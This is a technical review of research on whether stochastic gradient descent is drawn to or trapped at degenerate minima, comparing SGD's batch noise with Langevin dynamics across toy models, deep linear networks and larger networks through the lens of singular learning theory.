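Ziyin and colleagues prove a broader result for models with certain continuous symmetries, such as the trade-off between w₁ and w₂ in w₁w₂x. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant in this model, but SGD reduces its size. If s is the average of x(y − Qx) over the batch, each SGD step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²s². A run on one arm of the cross of minima therefore drifts toward the centre, which is favoured under SLT because of its higher multiplicity. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, w₁² − w₂² takes about 140,000 steps to halve.

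In the model with the w₁² factor, this mechanism weakens because the noise across the line shrinks in proportion to w₁. The slope shrinks even faster, as w₁³. After 5,000 steps, a run near w₂ = 1 is still about 0.07 from the line. However long it continued from there, the slope would move it only about 0.0025 further toward the origin, and the noise would add little. Corlouer and Macé left open whether such runs might eventually reach the origin, but on this estimate they would not.

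Pure Langevin dynamics would keep exploring the line, since its noise doesn't weaken there. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast when it cites the 2024 post.

### Noise that pulls SGD in

*Stochastic Collapse* traces many of its invariant sets, the regions that SGD can't leave, to mirror symmetries. Changing the sign of w₁ leaves the model (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² unchanged, so on the line w₁ = 0 every example's loss has zero slope in the w₁ direction, and a run on that line stays on it. In the model (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, the same change reverses the sign of the output, and SGD can leave the line.

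Ordinary networks have many such sets. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. With many common activation functions, a neuron's weights also stay at zero if they are all zero. In both cases, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons.

In both accounts, the noise disappears in some directions and SGD gets trapped. *Stochastic Collapse* adds that noise can also pull SGD toward the invariant sets where it gets trapped. Near such a set, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it, and proportional noise tends to shrink that distance. For example, a 10% increase followed by a 10% decrease leaves 99% of the original distance.

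In one dimension, the noise attracts SGD to an invariant point if

L″ + ½D″ > 0

where D is η/2 times the variance of the batch noise and both second derivatives are taken at the point. The result holds for a continuous-time approximation of SGD. Since D″ can't be negative, enough noise can make even a maximum of the loss attractive.

In the Corlouer and Macé model where runs stopped, L″ is zero on the line w₁ = 0, and the noise term is 2ηw₂⁴/B, or 0.001 at w₂ = 1. By the condition, the line attracts SGD, but noise alone would reduce a typical run's distance from it by only about 5% in 5,000 steps. The runs approached the line mainly because of the slope of the loss. At the top of the hump in the first simulation, the noise term is about 1.3, far too small to offset a curvature of −50, so runs move away from it.

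The pull seems much stronger in some real networks. *Stochastic Collapse* reports large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts, although the effect of batch size was more complicated.

The two accounts also differ on whether trapping departs from what SLT would favour. Corlouer and Macé's runs stop short of the most degenerate point. In *Stochastic Collapse*, the traps are simpler networks, which often have a lower learning coefficient, and the trapping can improve performance on new data. But strong noise can also hold a neuron's weights at zero when the data contain a signal for it to learn. Zero weights are then not a minimum of the loss, and with enough data the posterior would move away from them but SGD would stay.

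## Later theorems and experiments on larger models

Corlouer and Macé named the main limits of their results. Their models had one or two parameters and were linear in the input, and the data were synthetic and Gaussian. The toy runs also ended at minima, whereas training for large language models usually stops before convergence, near saddle points, where the loss slopes down in some directions and up in others. As a next step, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* proposes modelling SGD as a stochastic differential equation, with noise that depends on position and direction, and solving for the distribution of runs.

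Later work has removed each of these limits, but no single theorem removes them all. The theorems that cover the widest range of models assume that noise persists in flat directions, but batch noise does not persist there.

### Learning one feature at a time

In April 2026 Corlouer and colleagues carried out the proposal on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear functions in between. These networks are still linear in the input, and the theory still assumes Gaussian data. But they have hundreds of parameters, and their loss has many saddle points and large flat sets.

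The network learns to imitate a fixed matrix, the "teacher". Any matrix splits into features, each of which takes one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength s and sends it to one direction of the output. Let w be the strength the network has learned so far for one feature. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps gives

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

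w grows slowly while it is near zero, then faster, then levels off at s. Stronger features are learned first. If w starts at 0.001, features with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 reach half their final values after about 3.5, 4.7 and 7.5 units of time. In this pattern, called saddle-to-saddle learning, the loss falls in steps, and between steps the network stays near a saddle point where it has learned some features but not the next.

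Extra layers make the saddle at zero more degenerate, so training stays near it longer. A feature of strength 1 that starts at 0.0001 takes about 5 units of time to reach half strength in a two-layer network and about 50 in a four-layer one. The slope alone causes this slowdown, without any noise.

### Noise in deep linear networks

Corlouer and colleagues derived the exact covariance of the batch noise. Like the toy formula, it has two terms, one from the mismatch between network and teacher and one from label noise. The mismatch term is zero at a minimum that matches the teacher. If the label noise is equally strong in every output, the covariance at such a minimum is the label-noise variance times the Hessian, divided by the batch size. The noise therefore vanishes in flat directions here too, however many parameters the network has.

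To follow each feature separately, they assume that the weights are balanced and aligned. Balanced means that neighbouring layers carry each feature with equal strength. Aligned means that the network never sends one feature's input to another feature's output. With N layers and label noise of variance σ², the noise in w then has variance

(η/B) N² (2(s − w)² + σ²) w^(4 − 4/N)

per unit of time. The last factor makes the noise small at the start. Without label noise, the bracket makes it vanish at the end, so it peaks in between, at half of s for two layers and three fifths of s for four. A peak in the noise therefore signals that the network is partway through learning a feature. Using that signal requires knowing the feature's input and output directions, which the teacher supplies here but which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary network.

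Near the saddle at w = 0, the typical size of the batch noise shrinks as fast as the slope does, so the noise does little to help a run leave the saddle early.

Noise also adds a small drift to w, and the paper's formula for this drift appears to be wrong. For a two-layer network with a single feature, the formula gives a positive drift at w = 0, where both weights are zero and no batch can move them. A direct calculation gives (η/B)(2(s − w)² + σ²)w instead. Without label noise, this drift is at most 0.5% of the drift from the slope at the paper's default settings, so the error doesn't change the main conclusions.

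### The order and speed of learning

Most of the experiments used two or four layers of 12-by-12 matrices, a teacher with features of strength 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, batches of one example and a learning rate of 0.005. SGD learned the features in order of strength, as gradient descent does. In a six-layer network with five features, it went through the same stages as gradient descent but took longer. The peak noise was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, as the formula predicts.

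The differential equation reproduces the order of learning better than the speed. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the features, while a simulation of the equation took 30. The equation for a single feature doesn't explain why SGD is slower, since it implies that noise slows early growth in a two-layer network by only about 0.5%.

The two assumptions held only roughly. A few of the cross-terms that alignment rules out grew while the network was learning a feature, as expected, since input directions can be correlated by chance within a batch. From an ordinary random start, the imbalance between layers shrank relative to the weights, but mostly because the weights grew. Ziyin and colleagues had shown that batch noise pushes such networks toward balance, but without label noise this effect stops once the network matches the teacher.

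Without label noise, w should in theory settle exactly at s by the end of training. SGD did this, but the simulated equation left some spread. The spread shrank with finer time steps, which Corlouer and colleagues take as weak evidence that it came from simulation error. Noise of equal strength in every direction, as in ordinary Langevin dynamics, left a wider spread.

With label noise, w should follow a bell curve around s with variance (ηN/2B)σ²s^(2 − 2/N). For a two-layer network with σ² = 0.1 and s = 1, the standard deviation should be about 0.02. SGD produced a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the distribution would shrink to a point in the long run, but their formula gives no reason to expect this at a fixed learning rate, since label noise keeps w moving.

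These distributions describe what the network computes, but SLT also distinguishes between weights that compute the same thing. If the product w₁w₂ must equal some nonzero s, the minima form smooth curves on which λ is 1/2 everywhere, so no point is more degenerate than the others for SGD to prefer. The minima cross only when s is zero. This was the case for the teacher's nine absent features, but because the initial weights were small, every run started close to the crossing. The experiments therefore don't test whether SGD would move there from elsewhere. The order of learning doesn't show whether SGD prefers degenerate points either, because gradient descent produces the same order without noise.

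Noise may hardly affect which solution training reaches when every batch is new. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which image models and transformers switched from high to low noise during training and converged to the same solution as with low noise throughout. They also cite a result by Wang and Jacot in which noise does affect the solution. In linear networks with a penalty on large weights, SGD can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but not back, while Langevin dynamics can do both. SGD gets stuck at simpler solutions because its noise vanishes there, as in *Stochastic Collapse*, a paper a reader had recommended in a comment on the 2024 post.

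### Langevin noise along a flat valley

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) drops the assumptions that the model is linear and the data Gaussian. The theory covers any number of parameters and any loss that a power series describes near each point. This includes networks with smooth activation functions but not ReLU, which has a kink at zero. However, the theory describes Langevin dynamics, not SGD with batch noise.

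Larsson divides the points of zero loss into pieces according to λ and m. At low temperature, a run that starts on one of these pieces stays close to the zero-loss set, and Larsson derives how the run should move along that set. It drifts from less degenerate pieces to more degenerate ones, and the pull toward a more degenerate piece grows without limit as the run approaches it.

Larsson's example is the loss w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂), which is zero on both axes. If a run starts on the w₁ axis, sideways noise makes it drift toward the wider part of the valley, as in the toy valley that led to the origin. Averaged over the fast sideways motion, the pull on w₁ has strength (k₁/k₂)/|w₁|, in units of time that make the random kicks equally strong at every temperature. If k₁ = k₂, the run reaches the origin, which has the higher multiplicity, and stops there. If k₁ is larger, the w₂ axis has the lower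 λ, and the run crosses to it and never returns.

This seems to contradict the toy model (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², in which SGD stopped on the line w₁ = 0. Near that line the loss is proportional to w₂⁴w₁⁴, which corresponds to k₁ = k₂. Larsson's formula implies that half the Langevin runs starting at a distance of 1 from the origin should reach it within 0.36 units of time, or roughly 180,000 steps of size 0.01 at the temperature that corresponds to 5,000 examples. The earlier estimate implies that SGD runs would never reach the origin.

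The difference arises because Langevin noise doesn't fade near the valley floor, while batch noise does in this model. Larsson's result therefore supports SLT's prediction for training with injected noise but doesn't show that ordinary SGD would behave the same way.

Li, Wang and Arora required the loss to curve in every direction across the valley. Larsson drops that requirement but needs the noise to be equal in all directions, which they did not. The method doesn't extend directly to noise shaped like the Hessian, which Larsson singles out as especially interesting. Larsson also leaves open whether Langevin runs converge to the limiting motion the paper describes.

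### Which minimum wins in the long run

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, analyse SGD in discrete steps and allow general smooth losses. They use large deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events, to work out how often noise carries a run from one set of critical points to another. In the long run, the share of time SGD spends near set i is roughly proportional to exp(−E_i/η), where the energy E_i measures how hard it is for noise to bring runs to that set from the others. For every set of saddle points or local maxima, SGD visits some set of local minima exponentially more often.

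If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the energy depends only on the loss, so two minima with equal loss have equal energy whatever their λ. Runs could still favor lower λ. That preference would multiply the odds by a power of 1/η, which falls within the theorem's margin of error because that margin is exponential in 1/η. The theorem also treats a connected valley of minima as one set and doesn't determine where along the valley the runs end up.

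Azizian and colleagues also consider noise that grows with the loss and is stronger in more curved directions. With this noise, flatter minima have an advantage, and flatness matters more than depth. But flatness here means low curvature, so this is still not a preference for low λ.

All these results require some noise in every direction at every point, which rules out the toy models with two parameters.

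Even where the assumption holds, SGD may never reach its long-run behavior in practice. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) show in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that the time SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum grows like exp(E/η), where η is the learning rate and E depends on the barriers and the noise. They ran SGD 500 times at each learning rate on a function with three minima, and the times closely followed the predicted exponential. If E/η is 10, SGD takes about 22,000 steps, and halving the learning rate raises this to nearly 500 million. The exponent is zero only if every local minimum is also a global one.

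### Diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) tests a theory that compares SGD late in training to a fluid seeping through soil, using nonlinear networks with real images and text. A particle that diffuses freely covers a distance proportional to the square root of time, but dead ends and narrow channels slow it down. In the analogy, the low-loss parameters are the pores, and λ describes how their volume scales. The spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly a run spreads through them. The distance from the starting point should grow as t^(d_s/2λ).

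They fitted this law to several trained networks. The exponent was 0.33 for a language model with about a million parameters, so a thousand times as many steps take the weights about 10 times as far, compared with 32 times for free diffusion. It was 0.49, close to free diffusion, for a larger language model, and only 0.004 for the image classifier ResNet-18.

The very good fits are weak evidence that λ controls the motion, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the measured exponent and λ, so any power law would have fitted equally well. Slow movement doesn't require degeneracy either, because an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum also confines a training run. Their results from networks trained on handwritten digits are more informative. Across those networks, λ correlated strongly with how far the weights moved under SGD, though not under Adam, another common training method.

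The theory also links SGD to the posterior. If SGD reaches a steady state and its noise has a single strength D in some region, its distribution there is proportional to exp(−L/D), with the friction constant set to 1. Raising this distribution to the power nD, which statisticians call tempering, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior after n examples. Since D depends on λ and d_s, the power adjusts for how accessible each region is to SGD. In the version for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the result to plain SGD and to cases in which a steady state exists.

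To test it, they trained 500 small networks to separate two interleaved half-circles of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the estimated posterior did, but after tempering the two almost matched. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale in the correction by how well it fitted the SGD results. They also started their posterior sampling from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and λ, so the sampling could easily miss regions that SGD had not reached. Most SGD solutions had low estimated λ, but there was no comparison with less noisy training, so the experiment doesn't show that SGD's noise was the cause.

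"Accessibility" in this theory differs from the stickiness in the toy models. A particle in a porous medium takes a long time to leave a large space because it has so much room to wander, whereas the toy runs stopped because the noise and the slope faded.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker start with noise proportional to the Hessian, but then replace it with equal noise in every direction. They justify this by showing that the error goes to zero as the learning rate falls or the batch grows, but the noise itself goes to zero just as fast. For example, if the noise has variance h in one direction and zero in the other, the best single value is h/2, which is off by h/2 in both directions, however small h is. The replacement adds noise to the flat direction and so removes the cause of the stickiness.

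### Evidence from transformers

The transformer study that Corlouer and Macé cited does not depend on these assumptions about noise, because the researchers measured λ during actual training. They linked plateaus in λ to stages of training over which the network acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input.

The usual estimate of λ takes the average loss at points sampled around the current weights, subtracts the loss at the weights themselves, and multiplies the difference by n/log n. Researchers usually draw the samples with Langevin dynamics, which injects noise into flat directions. The estimate therefore describes the shape of the loss around the current weights, including directions in which batch noise might not move them. It also assumes the network is at a local minimum, which is doubtful in the middle of training.

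The transformer result supports using λ to detect changes in a network, but it doesn't show that SGD prefers low λ. Showing that would require comparing solutions with equal loss and checking which ones SGD reaches more often. Larsson takes a more favourable view, citing several studies as growing evidence that training favours more degenerate solutions, and that moves toward them at similar loss are associated with better performance on new data.

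In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's experiments with handwritten digits, networks trained with Adam had a lower average λ than those trained with SGD (3.1 compared with 12.5), but also a lower average test accuracy (90.4% compared with 94.1%). This doesn't contradict SLT, which links lower λ to better generalisation only at equal loss, and these averages combine runs with many different settings.
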